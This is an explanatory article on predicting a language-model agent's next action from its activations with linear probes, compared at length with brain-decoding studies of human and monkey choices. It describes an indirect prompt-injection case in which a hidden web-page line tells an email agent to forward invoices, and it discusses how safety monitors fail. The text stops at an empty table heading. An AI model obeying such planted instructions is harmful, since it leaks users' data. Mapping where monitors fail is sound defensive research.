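# Detecting a Model's Upcoming Action from Its Internal States

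## What it means to predict an action from internal states

Language models increasingly work as agents. They search the web, edit files or send messages by writing tool calls, short pieces of structured text that other software carries out. Researchers have begun to ask whether they can predict a model's next action from its internal states, the numbers it computes as it works, early enough for a person or a program to stop a harmful action. This is anticipatory monitoring, whereas the more common practice is to check what a model has already written.

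Suppose an agent manages a user's email, and the user asks it to summarize a web page. An attacker has hidden a line on that page instructing any AI system to forward the user's latest invoices to an outside address. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. After reading the page, the agent's next output will be either the summary or a call to a tool named send_email. Before the agent produces that output, a second program, the monitor, inspects its internal state and produces a score. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) proposes using such a score to decide whether to allow the action, send it for review, or block it.

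Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, tested monitors in simulated offices of this kind and argues that a flag is more useful before send_email runs than afterwards. Sinha also acknowledges that once the agent has written out the call, a simple rule about unsafe tools catches it without examining the model's internal states. Reading those states therefore matters most when such a rule can't determine whether the action is unsafe. For example, the same email may be routine if the user approved it but a leak if nobody did.

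### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that mix in information from earlier tokens. For example, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and the layers can remove the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

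Each layer adds its output to a running total that starts as the token's original vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Later layers take their input from it, so layers pass information to one another only through it. In large models, it can contain tens of thousands of numbers per token.

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one token, and monitors usually take theirs from the residual stream. A model with 80 layers produces 80,000 activations when it processes a 1,000-token web page. An upcoming action is an output or tool call that the model has not yet begun to produce. To predict one, researchers often read activations at the last token before the action would start, because the model computes its next token from the vector at that position. Obtaining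 activations takes almost no extra computation, since the model has to compute them anyway, but it requires access to the model's internals, which people who use the model only through a website don't have.

### How researchers train a probe

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from another model's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant b, and squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

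p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a sum of 2 gives about 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives about 0.12.

The weights w come from labelled examples. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, wanted to know whether a model's choice to call a tool is readable before the model writes its chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model produces before its answer or action. They ran models on a benchmark of requests, some of which called for a tool and some of which did not. For each run they recorded what the model did (y = 1 for a tool call, y = 0 for none) and saved the activation from just before the first reasoning token. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the average of

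−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

This quantity is close to zero when the score matches the label and grows without limit as the probe becomes confident in the wrong answer. Esakkiraja and colleagues leave out the constant b, which changes little. They train a separate probe for each combination of layer and position.

A probe with thousands of weights can fit its training examples by accident, so it has to be judged on held-out examples. Esakkiraja and colleagues divided their data into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set once. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

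Held-out tests can still overstate a probe's performance if the training and test sets are too similar. Sinha's best probe for unsafe tool calls scored 0.853 with an ordinary split, but averaged 0.795 when Sinha kept all cases built on the same user task on one side of the split. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, found worse faults in their own earlier data, where item numbers in the prompts correlated with the labels and the same requests appeared in both training and test sets. They later ran a separate study without those faults.

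Even a clean probing result shows only that the property is decodable, meaning that a classifier can recover it from the activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) stresses that researchers train the probe and the model separately, so a good score does not show that the model uses the information. It describes one way to check whether a probe is memorising examples, which is to retrain it on randomly assigned labels and see whether it still does well. Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention such as steering, in which researchers add a direction to the activations and see whether behaviour changes.

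For monitoring, a more practical comparison is between the probe and a text comparator, which sees only the text available at the same moment. If the comparator does as well as the probe, the activations have added nothing to the prediction. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) predicted which tool a request needed from the activations at the last prompt token, but a sentence encoder given only the request did about as well. The topic of the request was a situation cue, a feature of the prompt or task that correlates with an action and lets a probe score well without reading any decision. To separate the decision from this cue, the researchers shuffled the order of the available tools, which sometimes changed the model's answer while the request stayed the same. On one of three models, the internal reading then matched the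 answer given under that order 172 times and the answer given under the other order 75 times. On another model, it matched each answer 76 times.

### Four things a high score can mean

What the probe detects depends on the labels and on what correlated with them in the training data. If the monitor gives the mail agent a score of 0.95, we cannot tell from the score alone what the probe has detected.

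A probe can detect harmful content already in the text without predicting what the model will do. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a graphic depiction of domestic violence and the model declines. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests scores this case 0.998, while one trained to predict unsafe responses scores it 0.069. Both scores are correct, since the request is harmful and the response is safe. A company that wants to screen incoming requests may need only the first kind of probe, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a study of probes for Google's models, covers only inputs. But that kind of probe would flag the mail agent for reading the attacker's line, even if the agent were about to ignore it.

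A high score can also mean that the situation is risky, even if nothing in the text is harmful. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes probes trained to pick out conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences. Its high-stakes examples include a complaint about negligence on a construction site, and its low-stakes examples include friends arguing over where to have dinner. The model may handle the construction complaint well. An overseer can use the score to find conversations where a mistake would have serious consequences, but not to predict whether the model will make one.

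Inclination is closer to what anticipatory monitoring is meant to detect. A model is inclined towards an action when it is more likely than not, or more likely than usual, to take it, but might not. Researchers measure this by resampling: they run the model many times from the same point and count how often each behaviour follows. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski et al., 2026) did this with a questionable request that one small reasoning model sometimes refused. The model complied 70% of the time when its first sentence opened with "Okay, so I need to", and 40% of the time when it opened with "Alright, so I need to". Each figure rests on ten continuations, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. Still, a probe that correctly reported a 0.7 chance of compliance in the first case would be "wrong" in about three runs out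 of ten, and a better probe could not remove this error because it comes from chance.

In the strongest sense, predicting an action means detecting commitment, a state after which the action would follow in nearly all continuations. Kortukov and colleagues also found prompts on which all ten sampled responses behaved the same way, so the outcome looked settled before any reasoning. The share of such prompts ranged from 12% to 77% across models and tests. This evidence is only suggestive, because an action with a true probability of 90% would appear in all ten responses about a third of the time.

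Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, pin down a moment of commitment without resampling. They asked a small Qwen model questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and had it put the verdict at the end of a short templated reply. At each token before the verdict they computed

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

from the probabilities the model itself gave to finishing with either answer at that point. They date commitment to the first token at which the favoured answer is the one the model eventually gives, leads by at least 2 on this scale (about 88% to 12%), and stays in front from then on. On average that happened 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict became readable. It happened for some wrong answers too, so the measure tracks what the model will output, true or not.

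A live monitor cannot check the condition that the favourite never changes again, because this can be known only afterwards. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) also dates an agent's commitment to a move in retrospect. Moreover, a preference that held along one path does not show that nearly every other path would have led to the same action. Authors also use the word "commitment" differently, and Sinha applies it to the unsafe tool call the agent goes on to make.

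Sinha's experiments measure how easily these meanings are confused in cases like the mail agent's. One probe was trained to separate runs that ended in an unsafe call from all other runs, which included both attacked runs where the agent behaved safely and runs with no attack. It separated attacked-but-safe runs from clean ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but scored only 0.67 at predicting which attacked runs would turn unsafe. It had mostly learned to detect the planted text. After Sinha retrained on attacked runs alone, a probe reached 0.853 on the second task, so the activations did contain some information that predicted the unsafe call, but a text comparator built from word counts did about as well, at 0.855.

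### How far ahead a reading is taken

The horizon is how far before the action the monitor reads the model's internal states. Brain researchers measure it in seconds. For language models, the natural units are tokens, as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, or steps of an agent's task. Sinha defines the lead as the number of steps from the first flag to the unsafe call, so a lead of zero means the monitor flagged nothing before the call itself.

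The accuracy of a prediction is hard to interpret without knowing how far ahead of the action it was made, because prediction tends to get easier as the action approaches. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, gave agents pairs of tasks that differed in a single fact, such as a line of policy, that determined whether an action was authorised or forbidden. Right after the agent had seen that fact, a linear readout of its activations predicted a later violation with an AUROC of 0.580, barely better than guessing. Just before the tool call, once the agent had finished its reasoning for that turn, the AUROC was 0.941. By then, however, a monitor that read the written reasoning did slightly better than the readout. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a similar rise over a shorter span. A probe identified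 the next move of an agent running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after it, compared with 25% for guessing.

The awkward part for a safety team is that a longer horizon leaves more time to act on a weaker signal.

### Alarms, and how many of them are right

AUROC describes ranking, but a working monitor also needs a threshold, a score above which it raises an alarm. At a given threshold, the detection rate is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. Fayyazi and colleagues, for instance, set their threshold so that 10% of authorised critical actions in their development data would raise an alarm. On new tasks, their monitor flagged 84–98% of violations, depending on the model, and 7–14% of authorised critical actions.

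A threshold chosen on one kind of data can fail badly on another. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes on broad collections of harmful and harmless requests, where they reached AUROCs of 0.996 or higher on five models. On 70 pairs of requests, each with a harmful and a legitimate request about the same topic, their AUROCs fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. For a version of Llama, the threshold carried over from the original data blocked 69 of the 70 legitimate requests.

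An alarm's usefulness also depends on how rare harmful actions are. Suppose agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor flags 70% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Of 10,069 alarms, 70 are right, or 0.7%. In general, if a share π of actions is harmful, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, the share of alarms that are right (the precision) is

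πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

When π is tiny, harmless actions far outnumber harmful ones, so the share of alarms that are correct depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only 30 true alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% instead would leave about 100 false alarms, and roughly two in five alarms would be correct.

A detector's precision falls as the action it predicts becomes rarer, even if its detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests how well language models predict misconduct from the first part of a record of actions, calls neglecting this the base-rate fallacy. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. When attacks fall from 1% of interactions to 0.1%, its precision drops from 47.6% to 8.3%, but its AUROC does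 not change. For a detector of failing agent runs set at a 10% false-alarm rate, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives a precision of 25% if one run in twenty fails and 6% if one in a hundred does. A monitor also has more chances to raise a false alarm when an agent acts many times in one task.

A monitor with 0.7% precision can still be useful, depending on what happens after an alarm. If each alarm stops the agent and interrupts its user, people will probably switch the monitor off, since it raises 9,999 false alarms for every 70 harmful actions it catches. If each alarm instead sends the action to a slower, more careful check, that check has to cover only about 1% of actions, and those include 70% of the harmful ones. McKenzie and colleagues recommend using their probes in this second way. At a 1% false-alarm rate, their best probe caught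 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor they compared it with, and they judged the probe too weak to use alone where false alarms directly affect users.

Neuroscientists asked the same question about people, using brain recordings instead of activations, long before anyone could ask it about a language model. They also had the same disputes about what a successful prediction had actually detected and whether the person could still act differently, so we start with the human experiments.

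## Predicting a person's free choice from brain scans

In 1983 the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet and colleagues published an experiment in which people flexed a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it. They watched a spot of light that circled a screen once every 2.56 seconds, and after each movement they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the wish to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow negative drift in voltage that precedes voluntary movements. *Free Will and Neuroscience* (Lavazza, 2016) reports that for unplanned movements, the drift began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, and people reported feeling the wish to move about 350 milliseconds after the drift began. Libet's group concluded that the brain begins a voluntary act before the person is aware of deciding on it.

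The conclusion was controversial from the start. People may misjudge the position of a fast-moving spot by enough to make a measured gap of a third of a second unreliable. Participants also had only one movement to make, so the drift before it might reflect a general readiness to act. *The performance of mind*, a recent review, points out that Libet's participants had consciously agreed to move before any drift began, so at most their awareness of the exact moment came late. To find out whether brain activity predicts a choice, researchers had to give people at least two options.

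### Left or right, seconds ahead

Soon, Brass and colleagues (2008), in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, did this and looked much further back in time. Participants lay in a scanner and watched a stream of consonants that changed every half second. Whenever they felt the urge, they pressed a button with their left or right index finger and remembered which letter was on the screen when they decided. They then picked that letter out of the last three, or chose a hash sign if it was not among them. On average they waited 21.6 seconds before pressing, and they placed 88.6% of their decisions in the last second before the press.

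The scanner used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that trail nerve activity by a few seconds. Every two seconds it produced an image made up of voxels, cubes of tissue three millimetres wide. *The Unconscious Formation of Motor and Abstract Intentions* (Soon, 2017), a dissertation, gives the full methods. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the voxels inside a ball about nine millimetres in radius to tell the pattern before left presses from the pattern before right presses. This is much like training a linear probe on a language model, with voxels in place of activations. Each participant completed ten five-minute runs, and the researchers tested the classifier on each run after training it on the other nine. They moved the ball through the scanned part of the brain and repeated the procedure for every two-second step from ten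 seconds before the press to sixteen seconds after it.

In the 12 people whose data the team analysed, two brain regions carried information about the coming press before the reported decision. These were the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, and an area around the precuneus, on the inner surface towards the back. Classifiers predicted the press with about 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The information was present in the frontopolar cortex seven seconds before the decision. Because blood flow lags behind nerve activity, the activity itself may have occurred up to ten seconds before. Neither region was more active overall before one kind of press than before the other, so the information lay in the fine pattern of stronger and weaker voxels. Classifiers could identify the hand from activity in the motor cortex, which controls hand movement, only after the person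 had decided.

Misjudged timing cannot easily explain a seven-second lead. When eight of the participants later repeated the task outside the scanner and could report any letter, they still placed their decisions about one second before the press.

The 60% figure is the classifier's accuracy at labelling patterns that each combined several presses, not single presses. For each run, the researchers combined all the left presses into one pattern and all the right presses into another. A run held around ten choices, so each pattern combined about five presses. Combining presses reduces noise, so a forecast of a single press would probably be less accurate.

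The researchers also counted back from presses that had already happened, whereas a live forecaster would not know that a press was seven seconds away. When they tried to predict the timing, they found useful information in different regions, the supplementary motor area (SMA) and the neighbouring pre-SMA, which help prepare movements. Activity there became informative about five seconds ahead. In a stricter test on the pre-SMA, a classifier distinguished activity six seconds before the decision from activity ten seconds before it with 56.7% accuracy.

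### A stronger scanner, and a choice without hands

Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, repeated the button task in a stronger scanner, with voxels one millimetre wide and an image every 1.5 seconds. They scanned only the frontopolar cortex, so they could not check the precuneus. In the 11 people they analysed, activity in a spot on the left side predicted the press from about 7.5 seconds before the decision, and accuracy peaked at 57% just before it. The most informative frontopolar spot in the 2008 study was on the right. The 57% also comes from the position where decoding worked best across people, which tends to overstate accuracy. The replication supports the claim that some information is present early, but imaging the region in much finer detail did not make the prediction more accurate.

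Bode and colleagues also compared each pattern with the one just before it. Successive patterns grew more alike as the decision approached, with the correlation peaking at 0.44. The researchers suggest that activity drifts slowly towards a final pattern. Such a drift is hard to reconcile with a choice that was already complete seven seconds before the person became aware of it.

Because a button press always involves a hand, the early signals might have reflected preparation for a movement. In a 2013 study, which Soon reports in full, people chose between adding and subtracting instead. Every second the screen showed a new letter, a digit and four possible answers. After deciding, participants applied their chosen operation to the digits on the next two screens, then pressed the button for the corner with the right answer. The answers moved between corners at random, so participants could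 not prepare a finger movement along with the choice. The team scanned 22 people and analysed data from 17, who took 17.8 seconds on average to decide. Up to four seconds before the reported decision, activity in a frontopolar region predicted the operation with 59.5% accuracy, and activity in the precuneus region did so with 59.0%. For timing, the team this time worked on single trials and could recognise the last four seconds before a decision from pre-SMA activity with about 70% accuracy.

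Koenig-Robert and Pearson (2019), in *Decoding the contents and strength of imagery before volitional engagement*, extended the lead to 11 seconds when predicting which of two striped patterns participants would choose to imagine. But participants took about 5.5 seconds to choose, so on a typical trial the earliest signal came before the prompt to choose. That early signal looks more like an existing bias than a decision. Koenig-Robert and Pearson conclude only that earlier activity influences what people go on to imagine.

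### Guessing from the last choice

People are bad at behaving randomly. When someone asks them for a random series of two options, they typically switch from one to the other about 60% of the time. Lages, Boyle and Jaworska (2013), in *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?*, built an objection to the scanner studies on this habit. They give the example of ten choices between adding (A) and subtracting (S):

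S A A A S A S A S S

Each option occurs five times, so the series looks balanced. The imbalance shows up in which choice follows which:

| Current choice | Next choice is A | Next choice is S |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 times | 3 times |
| S | 3 times | 1 time |

Someone who always guesses that the next choice will differ from the last gets six of the nine later choices right. Tossing a coin for the first choice brings the expected score to 6.5 out of ten, or 65%. In earlier experiments, Lages and Jaworska had people perform two choice tasks from brain-scanning studies, including the left-or-right task. A classifier given only the previous choice, and no brain data, predicted the next one with 61.6% accuracy in one task and 64.1% in the other.

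This tendency to switch buttons could mislead a scanner study. Suppose some brain activity reflects the last press, perhaps because people recall it before making the next one. Activity that marks "the last press was right" will then occur more often before left presses than before right ones. A classifier trained to predict the coming press will pick up that activity and score above 50%, even though it has detected a memory rather than an intention. The last choice is then a situation cue. Selecting people who press both buttons equally often does not remove it, because they can still switch more often than they repeat.

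As evidence that choices were close to random, the original team had shown that a smooth curve fitted the lengths of runs of the same choice. Lages and colleagues replied that this curve had an extra adjustable parameter compared with the distribution that would serve as a test of randomness. That one-parameter distribution underestimated the number of short runs, and an excess of short runs is typical of people who switch too often.

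Soon, Allefeld and colleagues (2014), in *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*, conceded that in their own data, too, the previous choice predicted the next with about 62–64% accuracy. They also put the randomness of the choices at around 0.95 bits per trial, where 1 is perfectly random. A score this close to 1 doesn't rule out that level of predictability, since someone who switches 63% of the time and is otherwise unpredictable also scores 0.95.

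They denied, however, that a leftover trace of the last choice could explain their results, because the trace would have to be implausibly clear. Let a be the accuracy with which a scan reveals the last choice, and q the accuracy with which the last choice predicts the next. A forecast that works only through the last choice is right when both steps succeed or both fail:

accuracy = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

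If q is 0.63, a must be about 0.88 for a forecast to be right 60% of the time. Soon notes that accuracy was below 80% even in the motor cortex, where activity differed plainly between left and right presses. The comparison is rough because the scanner figures are for combined patterns, while the formula is for single choices.

Soon and colleagues tested more directly whether a trace of the previous choice had produced the original result. They reused the scans from 2008 and 2013 but trained classifiers to recover the previous choice instead of the coming one. If such a trace were responsible, these classifiers should have done better than the original ones, because they no longer depended on the weak link between one choice and the next. Instead, their accuracy was not above chance and was significantly lower than that of the original classifiers. Koenig-Robert and Pearson ran a related check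 on their imagery data and found no carry-over either. The timing also counts against a leftover trace, which should fade with time after the last press, because accuracy in these studies rose.

The reply deals well with the objection that the scans contained a leftover of the last choice, but a subtler version survives. A person who tends to switch hands may lean towards the other hand after a press, and that leaning may then drift for other reasons until they decide. It could predict the coming choice much better than it reveals the previous one, so it would pass the relabelling test. The leaning would be a real precursor of the choice, but an observer could have partly guessed it from the last press. Soon and colleagues themselves say that some causal process must link one trial to the next.

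To settle this, Lages and colleagues had proposed training separate classifiers for choices that follow a left press and choices that follow a right press. If the scans still predicted the next press within each group, they would contain information that the last choice does not. The 2014 reply reports neither this analysis nor the permutation tests that Lages and colleagues had recommended, which repeat an analysis with shuffled labels to see what scores arise by chance. For someone who only wants good predictions, the last choice is the equivalent of a text comparator for a language model. It is easy to record, and its 62–64% accuracy was at least as good as that of the brain scans.

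### A build-up that averaging can create

A separate dispute concerns the readiness potential, and with it the claim that the brain had already decided. To see the potential, researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average them backwards from there. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement*, argue that this procedure can turn ordinary fluctuations into an apparent build-up. Their model is a leaky accumulator, in which a quantity x stands for activity that pushes towards movement. In each short time step Δt,

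change in x = (I − kx)Δt + noise

Here I is a weak, constant push from the instruction to move at some point, and k is a leak that pulls x back down as it rises. Without noise, x would settle at I/k, and if that level were below the threshold for moving, the person would never move. Noise makes x fluctuate around I/k, and a movement starts when a random rise carries x over the threshold.

If the few seconds before each crossing are aligned at the crossing and averaged, the result is a smooth ramp, even though no single trial contains a moment when a ramp began. Every stretch ends high because only stretches that end high are included. Since x changes gradually, it also tends to be high just before the crossing, while further back the ups and downs cancel out. A share price averaged over the days before each record high would likewise seem to climb steadily towards the record, though nobody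 had fixed the date in advance.

The model also predicts that if an unpredictable interruption demands an immediate response from people who are waiting to move when they like, they will respond fastest when x already happens to be high. A slow negative drift should therefore precede the fast responses and begin well before the interruption, although nobody could have been preparing for it. Schurger and colleagues confirmed this in a second experiment.

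On this account, according to *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement*, the decision to move comes only about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people report deciding. Half a second before the movement, activity may already be high enough to make a movement likely, but it could still fall. The early part of the ramp would then show an inclination to move, with commitment coming late. The drift is also unreliable on single trials. *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain*, which surveys some of this work, reports that the voltage shifts in the positive direction in about a third of trials.

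Fluctuations may not fully explain the readiness potential. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) had people wait for a target, let them skip the wait whenever they chose, and compared these skips with instructed ones. Recordings from different trials became more alike before self-initiated skips, which suggests some consistent preparation. The accumulator model could reproduce this only with the added assumption that noise falls before such acts. The more recent study *Probing for intentions* describes the meaning of the readiness potential as still contested.

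The accumulator model is about when people move, while the main scanner result is about which option they choose. Averaging backwards from a press cannot by itself make left and right patterns differ, but sorting trials by choice could produce a similar selection effect. Suppose activity that favours left and activity that favours right both fluctuate, and people choose whichever is ahead when they decide. Researchers who sort the trials by outcome will then find a difference in the preceding seconds, as far back as the fluctuations persist. A classifier could therefore beat 50% several seconds ahead, even though the person had not yet decided. Soon considers a similar account, in which the two options compete until one wins and enters awareness.

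### Monkeys that change their minds

Electrodes inside the brain allow much more accurate predictions, but over much shorter periods. Lavazza describes a study in which Fried and colleagues recorded from single neurons in 12 people. From 256 neurons in the supplementary motor area, they predicted an impending decision to move with more than 80% accuracy, 700 milliseconds before the person was aware of it. They predicted only that a movement was coming, not which of two movements it would be.

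In *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex*, Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2015) predicted which of two targets a monkey would choose. They placed 192 electrodes in each of two monkeys, in the motor cortex and a neighbouring area that prepares reaches. On each trial, a screen showed two targets among barriers. In forced choices the barriers blocked one target, and in free choices the monkey could reach for either target and get the same reward. The monkey had to keep still for up to a second until a signal to go.

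The researchers trained a linear decoder on the neurons' recent firing, using only forced choices. At 200 milliseconds before movement, it identified the target in 99% of forced choices for one monkey and 94% for the other. The same decoder was right on 96% and 88% of free choices in the larger datasets, and on 80% in two smaller datasets from the second monkey.

The barriers are a possible situation cue, because the monkeys tended to take the easier target. In the session behind the 88% figure, an observer who saw only the maze would have predicted the choice correctly about 94% of the time, assuming that the four layouts came up equally often. In one of the first monkey's sessions, the same observer would have been right only a little over 70% of the time, while the decoder reached 96%, so at least in that session, neural activity predicted the choice much better than the maze did.

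Because the decoder produced a value at every moment, the researchers could track individual choices as they formed. Its output carried no information about the choice before the maze appeared, and its accuracy levelled off 200–250 milliseconds afterward. In 13% of free choices, the decoder clearly indicated one target and then switched to the other, although nothing on the screen had changed, compared with only 2% of forced choices.

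Kaufman and colleagues checked whether such swings were real changes of mind. On some trials, they blocked one of two open targets partway through. The decoded choice then swung about half the time, as expected if the monkey had already chosen the blocked target in half the cases. When the block came close to the go signal, one monkey reacted 68 milliseconds more slowly if the decoded choice had been the blocked target. For the other monkey, the difference was 24 milliseconds and not statistically significant. If these swings are real changes of mind, a forecast made early in such a trial would correctly describe the monkey's plan at that moment but wrongly predict its reach.

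### A weak instrument or an open choice

The lead times below are measured back from the reported decision for people and from the movement for monkeys. For the scanner studies, the lead time marks the earliest point at which decoding was better than chance. For the two electrode studies, it marks when the decoder reached the accuracy shown, though earlier readings also carried information.

| Study | Prediction | Lead | Accuracy |
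|---|---|---|---|
| Soon and colleagues, 2008 | Left or right press | 7 seconds | About 60% |
| Bode and colleagues | Left or right press | 7.5 seconds | 57% at its peak, just before the decision |
| Soon, 2013 experiment | Add or subtract | 4 seconds | 59.5% and 59.0% in two regions |
| Fried and colleagues | That a decision to move is coming | 0.7 seconds | Over 80% |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Left or right target | 0.2 seconds | 96% and 88% in the larger datasets |

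The predictions made several seconds ahead come from scanners, and those made just before the act come from electrodes. Any difference in accuracy could therefore be partly due to the instrument, so it doesn't establish that choices are mostly open several seconds ahead and mostly settled just before the act.

An accuracy of 60% fits two quite different situations. The choice may already be settled, while the scanner reads it wrongly two times in five. Or the scanner may read an early leaning perfectly, while the leaning goes on drifting until the person decides. Suppose the early and final leanings both follow bell curves centred on zero, where positive means left and negative means right, and have a correlation of r. The chance that they point the same way is

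1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This gives 60% when r is about 0.31. The early leaning then accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the final one, and a better scanner could not make a forecast based on the early leaning more accurate.

Researchers can estimate how much information a scanner misses by testing it on choices they know people have already made. In the add-or-subtract study, decoding after the decision was most accurate in the angular gyrus, which helps with arithmetic, at 64.2%. Soon also describes a control experiment in which seven people picked a hand on cue and held that choice in mind for several seconds before pressing. Decoding the hand from the motor cortex was 58.2% accurate during the wait and 81.3% accurate during the press. In the imagery study by Koenig-Robert and Pearson, decoding from the primary visual cortex was 91.7% accurate for patterns people saw and 66.9%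 accurate for patterns they imagined. A scanner can thus score around 60–65% on a choice that a person has already made and is keeping private. The 59–60% accuracy that researchers obtained before the decision therefore doesn't show whether the choice was still open or already settled.

The monkey recordings separate the two limits better. The decoder was almost perfect on forced choices, so most of the swings it showed in free choices probably came from the animals rather than the electrodes. But it could not use the last 200 milliseconds before a movement, so changes of mind in that time may explain some of its errors.

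The scanner studies cannot measure how settled a choice was seven seconds before the person made it, because researchers cannot resample a person from the same point as they can a language model. When the results appeared, the Max Planck Society's *Unconscious decisions in the brain* (2008) said that the final decision might still be reversible, and *Decoding and predicting intentions* (2011) proposed testing this by feeding predictions back to people in real time.

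## Stopping a person's movement before it starts

Predicting a movement live, early enough for the person to respond, is harder than working backward from a movement in a recording. A live monitor has to compute a new score many times a second and raise an alarm shortly before a movement, but not during the much longer periods when no movement is coming. According to *Detection of self-paced reaching movement intention from EEG signals* (2012), designers of most brain-controlled robots avoid this difficulty by assuming that users want to act only in well-defined periods, although people in daily life move when they choose.

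*The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement* shows that analyzing only the time before movements can make them seem predictable earlier than they are. Fifteen people viewed pictures of nature while electrodes on their scalps recorded voltage (electroencephalography, or EEG). In some trials they pressed a button when they wanted the next picture. In others the picture changed by itself, after a delay drawn from the person's own waiting times. A classifier trained to distinguish the run-up to a press from an earlier moment in the same trial succeeded a second or more before the press. When it instead had to distinguish that run-up from a similar wait that ended without a press, it did little better than guessing until about 0.1 seconds before the press. The first comparison appeared to succeed early even on simulated noise with no sign of a coming movement, because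 moments far apart in a slowly drifting signal tend to differ whether or not a movement follows.

The limit may come partly from EEG, which records brain activity only through the skull. *A brain-wide, trial- and time-dependent deterministic drive for self-initiated action decisions* reports that recordings from single neurons in eight brain areas in mice predicted the timing of voluntary actions up to several seconds ahead.

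### Which hand, at a known moment

In *Predicting Action Content On-Line and in Real Time before Action Onset*, Maoz, Ye and colleagues (2012) made live predictions but fixed the timing in advance. Epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons each played a game against the experimenter. After a five-second countdown, both players raised a hand. The patient won ten cents if they chose different hands and lost ten cents otherwise. Half a second before the signal to move, the computer predicted the patient's choice, and a tone in the experimenter's earphone indicated which hand to raise to win.

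The predictions were right 72% of the time for one patient and 63% for another, whose settings were averaged from earlier patients. The live system could follow only ten electrodes. When the researchers replayed recordings from seven patients through a larger version, accuracy rose to 83%, or 92% when it skipped the 30% of trials on which it was least confident. A safety monitor that skipped a case would let the action through unchecked. Maoz and colleagues compared their results with chance, not with guesses based on the patient's earlier choices.

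The patients never learned what the computer had predicted, so they raised whichever hand they had chosen and the researchers could check every prediction.

### The pedal game

Schultze-Kraft (2016), in *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment*, describes a game that relayed the prediction to the person about to move. Participants watched a circle on a screen, with one foot near a pedal. When the circle turned green, they waited two seconds, then could press the pedal whenever they liked unless the circle turned red, which was the signal not to move. They earned a bonus for pressing before any stop signal and for waiting longer before they pressed.

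The game had three stages. In the first, the computer gave stop signals at random times. The researchers then trained a classifier on each person's EEG, and in the second stage this classifier triggered the stop signals without the participants' knowledge. Before the third stage, the researchers told participants that the computer was trying to predict them and asked them to be unpredictable.

The linear classifier learned to detect the readiness potential, the slow voltage drift whose meaning researchers still dispute, by comparing the 1.2 seconds before each movement with the 1.2 seconds before each trial began. In the noise simulations described above, a comparison with the time before a trial also gave a false appearance of early success. During the game, the classifier computed a score every ten milliseconds, so a five-second wait produced about 500 scores, any of which could set off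 a false alarm. For each person, the researchers chose the threshold that put the most alarms in the last second before movement, assuming that earlier alarms were probably false.

Twelve people took part, but the team dropped two after the first stage because their classifiers performed near chance. The later results therefore come from ten people whose readiness potential was fairly easy to detect.

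| How the trial ended | Stage 1: random stop signals | Stage 2: classifier, participants unaware | Stage 3: classifier, participants told |
|---|---|---|---|
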